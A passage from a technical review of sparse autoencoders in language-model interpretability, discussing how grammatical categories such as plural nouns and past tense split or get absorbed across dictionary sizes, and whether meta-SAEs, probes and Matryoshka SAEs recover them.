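Even with 8,192 latents for Pythia-70m, the result would not refute the idea that categories split as dictionaries grow, because the model changes along with the dictionary. Gemma and Llama use much longer vectors, so they may represent plurality in a more unified way before an SAE is applied. The three models also differ in vocabulary size. Pythia-70m has about six tokens for each latent in the embedding dictionary, Gemma about 16 and Llama about four. Relative to vocabulary size, Gemma's dictionary is smaller than Pythia's, so it has less room for latents that represent single words.

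Embeddings carry no context, so a dictionary trained on them cannot develop separate latents for "drinks" as a noun and "drinks" as a verb. A general plural latent in the embeddings could still split by context at a later layer.

The SAE design matters too. Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent absorption, so an ordinary SAE of the same size might not keep we:533 or we:440 as general latents.

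### Possible duplicates

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found three plural latents in the first MLP layer of Pythia-70m (0:mlp:47, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829). This layer's output at a noun depends only on the noun's embedding, because an MLP layer processes each token separately and no information from other words has arrived yet. Latent 0:mlp:47 mainly marks animate nouns, but the other two have almost identical effects on later latents. Two latents for plural verbs in the last attention layer are also consistently active together.

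Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split single features spuriously. In a split by meaning, each new latent would cover a recognisable part of the category. If 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 are instead true duplicates, they should fire on the same nouns, and counting both would make the category look more fragmented than it is.

However, two latents can have similar effects without firing on the same nouns. If their decoder directions are nearly parallel, those directions will have similar dot products with any activation, and changing either latent will have similar effects, even if their encoders divide the nouns between them. Comparing which nouns each latent fires on would distinguish duplication from splitting. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest testing instead whether the weights of the model's own layers respond differently to the two directions. If they don't, the model doesn't use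 the distinction.

The number of latents found also depends on the search method. An early gradient search found all three latents when the subject came before a prepositional phrase or relative clause, but only 0:mlp:134 when the subject was inside a clause. When the researchers changed the other two latents directly, both had strong effects for these subjects too.

### Whether the singular needs a latent

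The searches found almost no latents for singular nouns. The only one in the embeddings was Llama's we:5548, which passed the cut-off only inside relative clauses. In Pythia-70m, singular noun latents appeared only in an extra set of long sentences, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for".

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default. Linguists call this kind of contrast privative, meaning that one value has a marker and the other has none. In Pythia-70m, it is easier to remove the plural marker than to make a singular noun behave like a plural one. Giving a plural noun the singular value of we:97 has a strength of 0.64 after a relative clause, while giving a singular noun the plural value has a strength of 0.21.

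Llama is an exception to this difference in strength. In the same type of sentence, its main plural latent has a strength of 0.46 when the change removes the plural value and 0.69 when it adds one. The shortage of singular noun latents is therefore better evidence for a default singular in Llama.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) provides separate support from individual neurons, without an SAE. In Pythia-1b, a group of neurons involved in agreement is highly active on plural subjects but only about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns.

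If singular is only the absence of plural, a good dictionary shouldn't need a latent for it. A labelled corpus can still make the missing latent look like a failure, because annotators mark every noun as either singular or plural. A successful probe for singular wouldn't show that the model has a singular direction. Suppose nouns share a direction $n$ and plural nouns add a direction $p$, with the two perpendicular and of length 1. A probe along $n - p$ gives 1 on singular nouns and 0 on plural nouns and other words, so it identifies singular nouns perfectly even though the model has no singular direction.

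A latent could do the same. If absorption stopped a general noun latent from firing on any plural, the latent would fire only on singular nouns, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a singular latent. So before asking whether a category has kept its latent, we have to check that the model represents the category as more than the absence of another.

The default applies to nouns. For singular verbs, Pythia-70m does have a latent at its output, wu:3016, which promotes forms such as "is" and "includes". This latent is active by default, and the most important effect of a plural subject is to suppress it.

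### An earlier and wider dictionary for Pythia-70m

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had already found latents for grammatical number in Pythia-70m. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the embeddings, the output of each layer, and the outputs of each layer's parts. For several sentence types, they identified a circuit, the set of latents that most affect the choice between singular and plural verbs.

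Their circuit for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes, each a latent or a reconstruction error at a particular word. Some latents detect the number of the subject, others detect the start of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form. The circuit therefore contains at most 86 latents for grammatical number, and probably far fewer. It is also incomplete, since the model kept only about 21% of its normal preference for the correct verb when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values. Many weaker plural latents could lie outside it.

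More than 85% of the latents in this circuit also appear in the circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase. Many of the noun-number latents also appear in simple sentences such as "The parents". These latents are therefore fairly general across sentence structures, which is different from being general across nouns.

Marks and colleagues also found that parts of the circuit in early layers typically handle specific tokens. A latent for one noun cannot help with another, so they left out the earliest layers when they tested how well a circuit worked on new sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov, by contrast, found broad plural latents in the same model's embeddings. A larger dictionary or the training method could explain the difference. Marks and colleagues used an ordinary L1 penalty, and their embedding SAE uses only about three latents per token, which leaves little room for a general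 plural latent beside the latents for the word itself.

Human annotators could miss some plural latents. When Marks and colleagues asked people to describe latents from the examples that activated them most strongly, they often named a topic and overlooked a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns.

### Past tense

The main study of tense latents is *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, by Brinkmann and colleagues. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. Each dictionary has eight latents per activation dimension, or about 32,800 for Llama-3-8B.

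For each language and grammatical property, the researchers trained a probe on the sum of a sentence's activations, then estimated how much each latent affected the probe's output. A few latents had most of the effect, and many others had weaker effects. The researchers chose to keep the top 32 for each probe, so 32 is not a measure of how many latents are needed to represent past tense.

Brinkmann and colleagues show examples of latents that respond to past tense across languages, so these latents cannot depend on one verb's spelling. For most grammatical properties, several latents are influential in nearly all the languages that mark the property. This suggests that past tense has several broad latents rather than one, though they may overlap or respond to different signs of past time.

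Summing over the sentence makes it harder to tell what the latents respond to. A probe can use a word such as "yesterday" as evidence of past tense, so a latent that affects the probe might not fire on verbs. To measure coverage, a researcher would have to record separately whether a latent fires on "walked", "went" and "was".

The researchers also tested whether changing a single latent during translation could change the output, for example from present to past tense. For each property, they picked one latent by inspecting its activations and set it to a multiple of its highest recorded value. This often worked, but for some properties it often failed. Even consistent success would be little evidence about absorption, because forcing a latent to be active bypasses the encoder, where the gaps occur.

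Brinkmann and colleagues also report shared latents for "singular". Singular number and masculine gender have 40.6% of their multilingual latents in common, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of properties. This doesn't contradict the shortage of singular noun latents in the embeddings. They probed whole sentences at a middle layer, and pronouns such as the French "il" mark singular and masculine together. A latent for such pronouns would help both probes without being a general latent for singular nouns.

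Other work has found latents that aren't specific to tense. Marks and colleagues describe a mechanism in Pythia-70m that responds to present-tense verbs, participles and adjectives that can come before "to", as in "They were excited to". These words are grouped by what can follow them rather than by tense. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the automatic description of one latent in Llama 3.2 1B covers Bulgarian word endings that mark tense, number, gender, case or aspect. The description of another latent covers Turkish and German endings and short function words. Automatic descriptions can be too broad, but these examples suggest that even a large dictionary can have latents for grammatical endings in general. Such latents may form more easily where the tokenizer separates an ending from its word.

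*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) studies tense together with aspect, the distinction between forms such as "walked" and "was walking". It treats past, present and future as separate binary features and uses probes and steering to test how models represent and use them. Earlier work usually distinguished only two tenses. The finer distinctions matter for dictionaries because an apparent split in a past-tense latent may actually be one latent for the simple past and another for the past progressive.

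### Changing only the size of the dictionary

*Gemma Scope* (2024) includes SAEs that could be used to test the effect of dictionary size directly. They were made for studying feature splitting and come in six sizes, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. One series is trained on activations after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and another on activations after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs within each series have matching sparsity penalties. At these depths, unlike in the embeddings, the activation at a noun or verb can include context from earlier words.

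Nobody appears to have tracked plural nouns or past-tense verbs across different sizes of these dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* reports that the typical latent fires less often as the dictionary grows. Splitting would cause this, but so would new latents for rare things, and a plural latent that fires often could remain unchanged among thousands that rarely fire.

Tian and colleagues made the closest measurement of gaps, comparing 29 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They measured how often a latent fires on new text that resembles its own examples. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million, so the failure rate roughly doubled. The decline remained after they accounted for how often the latents fire. Among SAEs of the same size, those with more active latents per token scored higher.

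The average covers all kinds of latent, so we can't tell whether grammatical ones do better or worse. Still, given this average, a general plural latent in a small dictionary is weak evidence that a larger dictionary for the same layer would have an equally reliable one.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead keeps the dictionary at about 16,000 latents and changes the model. It uses crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn one dictionary for several versions of a model, here taken from different stages of training. Its tests of subject–verb agreement include separate sets for regular plurals such as "dogs" and irregular ones such as "children". Running both sets on dictionaries of different sizes would show whether a general plural latent stops activating on irregular nouns sooner than on regular ones as the dictionary grows. The nouns in the two sets would have to be equally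 common, because the latent is predicted to stop activating on frequent words first.

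## Can a split category be put back together from its pieces?

When the latent for "dogs" absorbs the plural direction, that direction stays in the dictionary as part of the latent's decoder direction. A researcher who knows which latents represent plural nouns can recover much of the category by averaging their decoder directions. Recovering it without that knowledge is harder, and nobody appears to have done it for a grammatical category.

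### Averaging the pieces

Suppose a dictionary has split plural nouns into $n$ latents, one per word, whose decoder directions point along $p + d_1$, $p + d_2$ and so on. As before, $p$ is the plural direction, each $d_i$ is specific to one word, and all of them are perpendicular and have length 1. Averaging keeps the plural part whole and shrinks the word parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p + d_i) = p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

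The squared length of this vector is $1 + 1/n$, so its cosine similarity with $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}.$$

For nine latents this is 0.95. The average also distinguishes plural from singular for words outside the nine. If the activation at "geese" is $p + g$, its dot product with the average (scaled to length 1) is 0.95, while "goose", with activation $g$, gives 0. Checking whether any of the nine latents fires would miss "geese".

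Recovering the category after absorption doesn't even require averaging in this idealised case, because the general latent's decoder direction is still $p$. The dot product of $p$ with the activation is 1 on both "dogs" and "cats".

Real latents can contain much less of the general direction. Chanin and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only 0.12 between the latent for "short" and the "starts with S" direction. If each latent has a similarity of $a$ with the general direction, the similarity of the average is

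$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a^2)/n}}.$$

| Latents averaged | Similarity if $a = 0.71$, as in the example | Similarity if $a = 0.12$, as for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.77 |
| 600 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

The word parts may also have something in common. If all nouns share a "noun" direction as strong as $p$, averaging any number of plural latents gives a mixture of "noun" and "plural" whose similarity with $p$ is at most 0.71. Subtracting the average of the matching singular latents would remove the noun part, but the researcher would need to know which latents are singular as well as which are plural.

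### A second autoencoder for the decoder directions

Leask and colleagues looked for shared components without choosing the latents first. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, with about four active for each decoder direction.

This setup should favour general components. The meta-SAE has far too few units to give each word its own. Each decoder direction also counts equally in the training data, however rarely its latent fires, so a category that has split into thousands of latents is common in this data.

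The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. To test whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers had a language model describe the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The components of a rugby latent included sports and words starting with R, and those of an Android latent included mobile phones and, less plausibly, Californian cities. None of these components is grammatical, but the spelling ones are encouraging because researchers have measured absorption in first-letter features, and here those features reappear as separate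 units. A natural next step would be to search for plural or past-tense meta-latents.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on the model's activations. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from ordinary SAEs made the decompositions only slightly worse. So if a small dictionary has a plural latent, that latent's direction might help identify the plural pieces in a large one.

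Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to compare BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. In their largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka. Shared structure grew with dictionary size only for BatchTopK. This fits the idea that as ordinary dictionaries grow, they increasingly repeat the same components in different latents.

In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trains the two autoencoders together and penalises the main one for decoder directions that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. With Levinson's settings, the penalty for a latent is $e^{-\text{error}}$, where the error is the squared distance between its direction and the meta-SAE's reconstruction. If the meta-SAE has learned $p$ but not the word part, the penalty is 0.61 for a merged "dogs" latent and 0.37 for a latent with only the word part. The penalty therefore discourages the merging that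 produces absorption, at least in this simple case.

On GPT-2 large, the method reduced the average co-occurrence of latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, while squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. But in Levinson's examples the latents became narrower. One latent for "too" became two, for "too hot" and "me too", and a latent for "let" became three. The new latents distinguish grammatical uses of a word, which is useful, but they don't group different words together. Their descriptions weren't clearly better either, since the original "too" latent scored 0.727 and its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

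### Clustering by direction or by firing

Clustering is a simpler way to look for pieces of the same category. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* grouped the decoder directions of published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For Mistral-7B, it linked any two directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The median cluster of more than three latents had 1.67 times as many latents as dimensions needed to capture 80% of their variance. The ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2, which the paper clustered by a different method. So groups of latents that fire separately share directions, although the ratios don't show what those directions represent.

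The threshold of 0.5 equals the similarity between any two pieces in the averaging example. For two latents as weakly aligned with the general direction as "short" is, the shared part would contribute a similarity of only 0.014. That is less than the typical similarity between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations, which is about 0.02 in magnitude. Clustering latents by pairwise similarity would therefore miss such a category, even though averaging several hundred of its latents could recover it.

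Other researchers group latents that fire together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) did this for a driving model and found four clusters of 27 to 64 latents. The clusters separated left and right turns from driving straight, and slow from fast driving, although the clustering used neither route nor speed.

This would not work for plural nouns that have split by word, because the latents for "dogs" and "cats" never fire on the same token. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. Comparing the latents' effects on the model's output, input by input, doesn't help either, because two latents that never fire together have, to a first approximation, no measurable similarity by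 that method.

Firing patterns become useful again if a smaller dictionary still has the general latent. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting, a piece's similarity to the general latent is the square root of the piece's share of the general latent's activation energy (its average squared activation). A "dogs" latent that accounts for 4% of the energy would have a similarity of 0.2. Comparing each latent in the larger dictionary with the smaller dictionary's plural latent could therefore find the pieces, but those for rare words would have similarities so low that they would be hard to tell from chance overlap. The experiments mainly compare SAEs trained from different random starting points, so they don't test this on a known category.

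### SAE probes and ordinary linear probes

With labelled examples, a researcher can skip clustering and train a probe on as many latents as the category needs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested such probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy improved with more latents per probe and with a higher L0, while dictionary size made little difference. We would expect this if splitting spreads information across latents without destroying it. The part-of-speech classifier that used 498 latents is a similar case.

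The number of latents required can be large. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, gave their SAE probes 1,024 latents because earlier results had kept improving up to about 512. They also tried a dictionary of 262,000 latents, which did worse than one of 16,000. But the larger dictionary also had a lower L0 (259 against 408), so its size may not have been the cause.

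An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations usually does at least as well as a probe on SAE latents. In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets. They were no more useful when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. One reason is that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation, and a probe on the latents can't use what is missing.

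Some studies have reported better results for SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined tokens this way, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens. They also object that Gallifant and colleagues, whose SAE probes did well on safety-related tasks, compared them with probes that used only one token.

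Errors in the test labels don't explain the gap. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations whose true features are known, linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

Kantamneni and colleagues did find a case in which a single latent did better than probes. The latent, from a dictionary of about a million, fires on ungrammatical sentences. On sentences that a standard grammar dataset appears to have labelled wrongly, it was more accurate than probes trained on the dataset's labels. Probes can learn the errors in their labels, but SAEs are trained without labels. The latent's overall AUC was a modest 0.76, but it shows that a very large dictionary can have a latent for a broad property of sentences.

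Good labels already exist for plural nouns, so an ordinary probe is the better detector. Regrouping is still useful for identifying which latents carry the plural direction, which matters for using the dictionary to change or explain the model's behaviour.

### Using the general latent alone

A detector built on an absorbed general latent misses members such as "dogs". A detector can also miss cases when it is used on a different kind of text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99) but did not fire on its French translation (AUC 0.64 on the French test). A test set drawn from the same kind of text as the training set would not have revealed this failure.

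Switching off the general latent has a similar problem. It has no effect on "dogs", where a latent specific to that word supplies the plural direction $p$. Removing $p$ from the activation itself would avoid this, but requires a good estimate of $p$.

The problem may be smaller for grammar than the earlier argument suggests. Brinkmann and colleagues switched off the latents that mattered for a grammatical property in at least two languages. In Llama-3-8B, their grammatical probes' accuracy fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. It fell to 64% when they switched off only the quarter of these latents shared most widely across languages, so a small set of latents carries most of what the probes use. If thousands of English word latents had each taken over part of the plural direction, the probes should have kept more of their accuracy. However, a latent shared across languages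 may still be specific to one word and its translations, and the probes used whole sentences, so the result doesn't rule out gaps on individual nouns.

Splitting also complicates circuit diagrams, which show how latents influence one another and the model's output. A "dogs" latent may supply the subject's number in the diagram for "The dogs", and a "cats" latent may supply it in the diagram for "The cats". A diagram covering many nouns needs many nodes for this one role. Researchers often merge such nodes by hand into "supernodes". *ADAG* (2026) automates this by clustering latents with similar causes and effects. This could group the "dogs" and "cats" latents even though they never fire on the same token, since both affect the verb in the same way.

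Language models can also do the grouping, but the result depends on their instructions. The prompt in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) mentions plural nouns as a pattern to look for. The prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes an instruction to leave grammatical patterns ungrouped unless they are central to the text being analysed. Checking whether the groups mean anything requires a causal test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) suppresses one group while amplifying another, and compares the effect with that of intervening on random latents and on the most influential latents regardless of group.

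### Categories without labels

The main objection to regrouping is that the most reliable methods need labels. SAEs are appealing because researchers can use them to find what a model represents without specifying it in advance. If a researcher already has to know about plural nouns to regroup the features that represent them, a linear probe would have found the direction with less work.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer the best reply in *Position*, which argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. On their view, a latent only has to suggest a concept. Once researchers have named the concept, they can label the data for it directly, which will reveal the cases the latent missed. Someone who had never heard of grammatical number could notice a latent that fires on "lamps", "trucks" and "batteries", guess that it marks plurals, and label a corpus to check. It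 wouldn't matter that the latent misses "children", because the researcher would no longer be using it to find plurals.

This reply works for absorption, where an incomplete general latent remains to suggest the category. It is weaker for complete splitting, because a researcher who sees only separate latents for "dogs", "children" and "years" has no single latent that suggests grammatical number. Peng and colleagues regard precise latents as a strength, since a "rabbit" latent that fired on every animal would have been little use for showing that a model plans a rhyme in advance. But with latents this precise, meta-SAEs or clustering would have to group the words in a broad category before anyone could think of its label.

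## Do Matryoshka autoencoders recover coarse categories?

Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce the absorption of first-letter features, and in one small model they keep a latent for female words that an ordinary SAE of the same size loses. There is much less evidence on grammar. One published experiment tests how well single Matryoshka latents identify plural nouns, but it doesn't show which plurals those latents miss, and no study appears to cover tense. A serious objection is that the training that keeps a general latent active can also mix parts of more specific features into it.

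### Why "dogs" can't be left to a later latent

A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in order and has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first few latents, then more of them, and finally the whole dictionary. The reconstruction from the first $s$ latents is

$$\hat{x}_s = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{s} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

and the loss adds up the results for every length $s$ in a set $\mathcal{P}$:

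$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{P}} \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_s \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f_{1:s}(x)) \Big)$$

Each of these initial stretches of the dictionary is called a prefix. The second term is the sparsity penalty on the latents in the prefix. BatchTopK versions don't need this penalty.

Suppose the latent for plural nouns comes early in the order and the latent for "dogs" comes late. Suppose also that there are only two prefixes, the full dictionary and one that ends between these two latents. As before, the activation at "dogs" is the plural direction $p$ plus the word's own direction $d$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent.

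| Arrangement | Active in the short prefix | Error there | Active in the full dictionary | Error there | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | plural noun | 1 | plural noun, the word "dogs" | 0 | $1 + 3\lambda$ |
| Absorbed | nothing | 2 | the word "dogs", carrying $p$ as well | 0 | $2 + \lambda$ |

The short prefix has no "dogs" latent, so if the plural latent stays off, the prefix reconstructs none of $p + d$ and the error is 2 instead of 1. Absorption still saves activations, but now it also reduces accuracy, so the separate arrangement has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1/2. In an ordinary SAE, absorption has the lower loss at any penalty above zero. With $n$ prefixes ending between the two latents, the limit on $\lambda$ rises to $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.8 for four prefixes.

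The nested loss should also discourage compounds. Once the plural latent fires on "dogs", a later latent only has to add the noun, and a single "dog" latent can do that for both singular and plural.

Like the argument in *HiPACE*, this calculation assumes that the early latent already points along the parent direction. It also assumes that a prefix ends between the parent and the child.

### Fixed and random prefixes

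Bussmann and colleagues tried fixed prefix lengths, set before training, and random ones, drawn anew at each training step from a distribution that favours short prefixes. The two performed similarly on dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, but random prefixes did slightly worse on some probing and concept-removal tests, so the researchers used fixed ones for their main experiment. Their main dictionary has 65,536 latents, with shorter prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720.

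Fixed prefixes do not discourage absorption between latents in the same group. If the plural latent is number 300 and a latent for "people" is number 1,500, every prefix contains both, so $n$ is zero and absorption lowers the loss just as it does in an ordinary SAE. Random prefixes can separate any two latents, but they rarely separate neighbours. Parent and child are likely to be neighbours when the child is about as common as the rest of its category. "The" may account for around half of all determiners, so a latent for "the" and a latent for the other determiners would be about equally useful and could easily end up side by side.

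Under the rule of thumb from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a word is at risk of splitting off from its category into its own latent when its frequency is at least about one over the number of live latents. For a first group of 2,048 latents, that is about one token in 2,000. Function words such as "the" and "is" easily qualify, and a few very common plurals might too. The public dictionaries described in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* have a first group of only 128 latents, which raises the threshold to about one token in 128. No plural noun is that common in ordinary English, but "the", "of" and "and" are. These estimates are rough because the rule comes from much larger, ordinary dictionaries. They suggest that a small first group would prevent this splitting for plural nouns but not for determiners.

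A child can also come before its parent if the model represents it much more strongly. Suppose a parent feature occurs on 30% of tokens with strength 2, and its child on 15% with strength 10. Leaving out the parent adds an average squared error of $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$, compared with $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$ for the child, so training should learn the child first. Any prefix that contains the child's latent but not the parent's then has lower error if the child's latent also includes the parent direction, so the nested loss encourages absorption instead of preventing it.

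This argument is theoretical and matters most for children that make up a large share of their category. If a word makes up a share $q$ of the category, its own direction has to be more than $1/\sqrt{q}$ times as strong as the category's. The threshold is 10 times for a noun that makes up 1% of plurals, and about 1.4 times for a word that makes up half of a closed class.

### Female words and first letters

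Bussmann and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data with a known tree of features. The ordinary SAE showed the usual gaps, where parent latents were off whenever a child latent fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed on, and their decoder directions closely matched the true features, apart from small amounts of other features.

The TinyStories experiments extend this to a real but very small language model. The 300-latent dictionary has a latent for "female words". In the ordinary 25,000-latent dictionary, the closest latent to it fires only on forms of "she". A Matryoshka SAE of the same size has a latent whose activations correlate at 0.98 with those of the original, along with latents for "Sue", for "Lily", and for female names in general. The large Matryoshka dictionary therefore gained the specific latents without losing the general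 one, which is what survival means here.

The main test used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained the Matryoshka SAEs on the same data, in the same order and with the same settings as the ordinary SAEs from *SAEBench*, so differences in training are unlikely to explain the results. The table compares dictionaries with 65,536 latents at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
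|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell by about 90%. A low absorption rate can also mean that no general latent formed, and the letter latents' recall is missing from both of the first two rows. Two other results make that explanation less likely. On 35 classification tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news, the best single Matryoshka latent beat the best BatchTopK latent at every sparsity tested. The Matryoshka decoder directions were also less similar to one another, as expected if fewer latents carry a shared general direction.

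The loss in reconstruction is small and hard to avoid, since an SAE without absorption has fewer active latents left for everything else. The effect on the language model's predictions was even smaller. When reconstructions replaced its activations, the model predicted text about as well with Matryoshka SAEs as with the competing designs, especially at high L0. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

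Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage on a model trained to play chess, where the board position provides known features. They did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. The features of a board position may have too little hierarchy for nested training to help.

### What happens as the dictionary grows

Bussmann and colleagues also compared dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging the results over three sparsity levels. The Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure as they grew, while the other designs often got worse. In an earlier experiment on layer 8 of the same model, the absorption rate stayed at about 0.03 across the nested sizes of a single Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, but rose with size to about 0.29 in separately trained BatchTopK SAEs.

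Part of this stability follows from the design. After training, a fixed threshold decides whether each latent fires, so an early latent has the same activation whether or not the later ones are in use. If a plural latent among the first 2,304 fires on "dogs", adding the other 34,560 can't switch it off. During training, though, the later latents affect the early ones, because the researchers used the error of each longer prefix to adjust every latent in it.

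Blocking that influence reduced absorption further at low L0, but the reconstructions became less useful to the language model and single latents did worse in the probing tests. Other changes to the design involved similar trade-offs:

| Change to the standard design | Absorption | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups instead of five | higher | the model's predictions suffer less |
| Ten groups instead of five | slightly lower | predictions suffer more, and latents are harder to interpret |
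| Short prefixes count for less in the loss | higher | predictions about as good as with BatchTopK |

The calculation for "dogs" predicts this pattern. With fewer boundaries, or a smaller weight on the short prefixes, a gap in the general latent adds less to the training loss. A Matryoshka SAE therefore keeps the pressure towards absorption but adds an opposing pressure, whose strength the designer chooses.

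### An exception where only the word matters

A broader comparison in the TinyStories model included every latent in the small reference dictionaries, not only the one for female words. Each was matched to the latent in a 25,000-latent dictionary whose activations correlated most strongly with its own, and these correlations were averaged. The average was higher for Matryoshka SAEs than for ordinary ones at most places in the model, at least for the smaller reference dictionaries. The exceptions were the residual stream before the first block and the output of the first attention layer.

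Before the first block, the activations are embeddings without context. The first attention layer outputs a weighted mixture of information about the current token and earlier ones, when the model has done little other processing. In both places, the activations are close to a record of which words are present.

This could be a problem for grammatical number, since English mostly marks it in the form of the noun, so "child" and "children" already differ in their embeddings. If nested training helps only after the model has combined words with their context, it might do little for plural nouns at the point in the model where number is easiest to read from the word alone.

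But the measure compares large dictionaries with small ones, not with known categories. A small dictionary of embeddings may itself contain arbitrary groups of words, in which case a Matryoshka SAE with better categories would not score higher. The study of grammatical number doesn't settle the question either. Its Matryoshka dictionaries for embeddings had one main plural latent in Gemma and Llama but several, divided by meaning, in Pythia-70m, and it included no ordinary SAE for comparison. A fair test of plural nouns would need to compare Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs at both the embeddings and a later layer.

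### Hedging makes the coarse latent a mixture

The case for Matryoshka training assumes that a small group of latents would learn clean general features if it had to reconstruct the input without the other latents. *Feature Hedging* challenges that assumption. A small group has too few latents to give every specific feature its own, so the general latent can reduce the remaining error by including a little of each missing feature.

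Take a parent $p$ with two children, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that never occur together. Each occurs in 40% of the parent's cases, and the parent occurs alone in the other 20%. All three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with one latent and no biases has to reconstruct all three kinds of input with a single direction $u$, also of length 1. The best it can do is reproduce the part of each activation that lies along $u$, which leaves a squared error of

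$$\lVert x \rVert^2 - (u \cdot x)^2.$$

The average squared length of the activations is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$. If $u$ is exactly $p$, the latent captures 1 of this and the error is 0.8. Now let $u$ lean equally towards the two children, at an angle $\theta$ from $p$. The average amount captured is

$$0.8\left(\cos\theta + \frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 + 0.2\cos^2\theta,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1.34 when $\cos\theta$ is about 0.86. The error drops to 0.46. So the best single direction has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the parent and 0.36 with each child. The pure parent direction isn't optimal even though the latent has no competitor.

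A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove this mixture, because the children occur only with the parent, and mixing their directions into the latent never makes it fire on more tokens. *Feature Hedging* reports the same effect in trained SAEs. In a toy model with one child that occurred in 20% of the parent's cases, the latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. The calculation above gives a ratio of 0.24.

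Applied to word frequencies, the calculation suggests that hedging should affect some grammatical categories much more than others.

| Category represented by one latent | Share of each member | Cosine similarity with the category's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent with two common children | 40% and 40%, parent alone 20% | 0.86 |
| Determiners, with the invented shares used earlier | "the" 55%, "a" 25%, "this" 12%, three others 8% | 0.83 |
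| 1,000 plural nouns | proportional to 1/rank | 0.98 |

No single plural noun is common enough to pull the latent far from the plural direction. Features shared by many nouns, such as "person", could pull it further, but the table omits them. A determiner latent would lean heavily towards "the" unless "the" had its own latent in the same group, in which case absorption could return.

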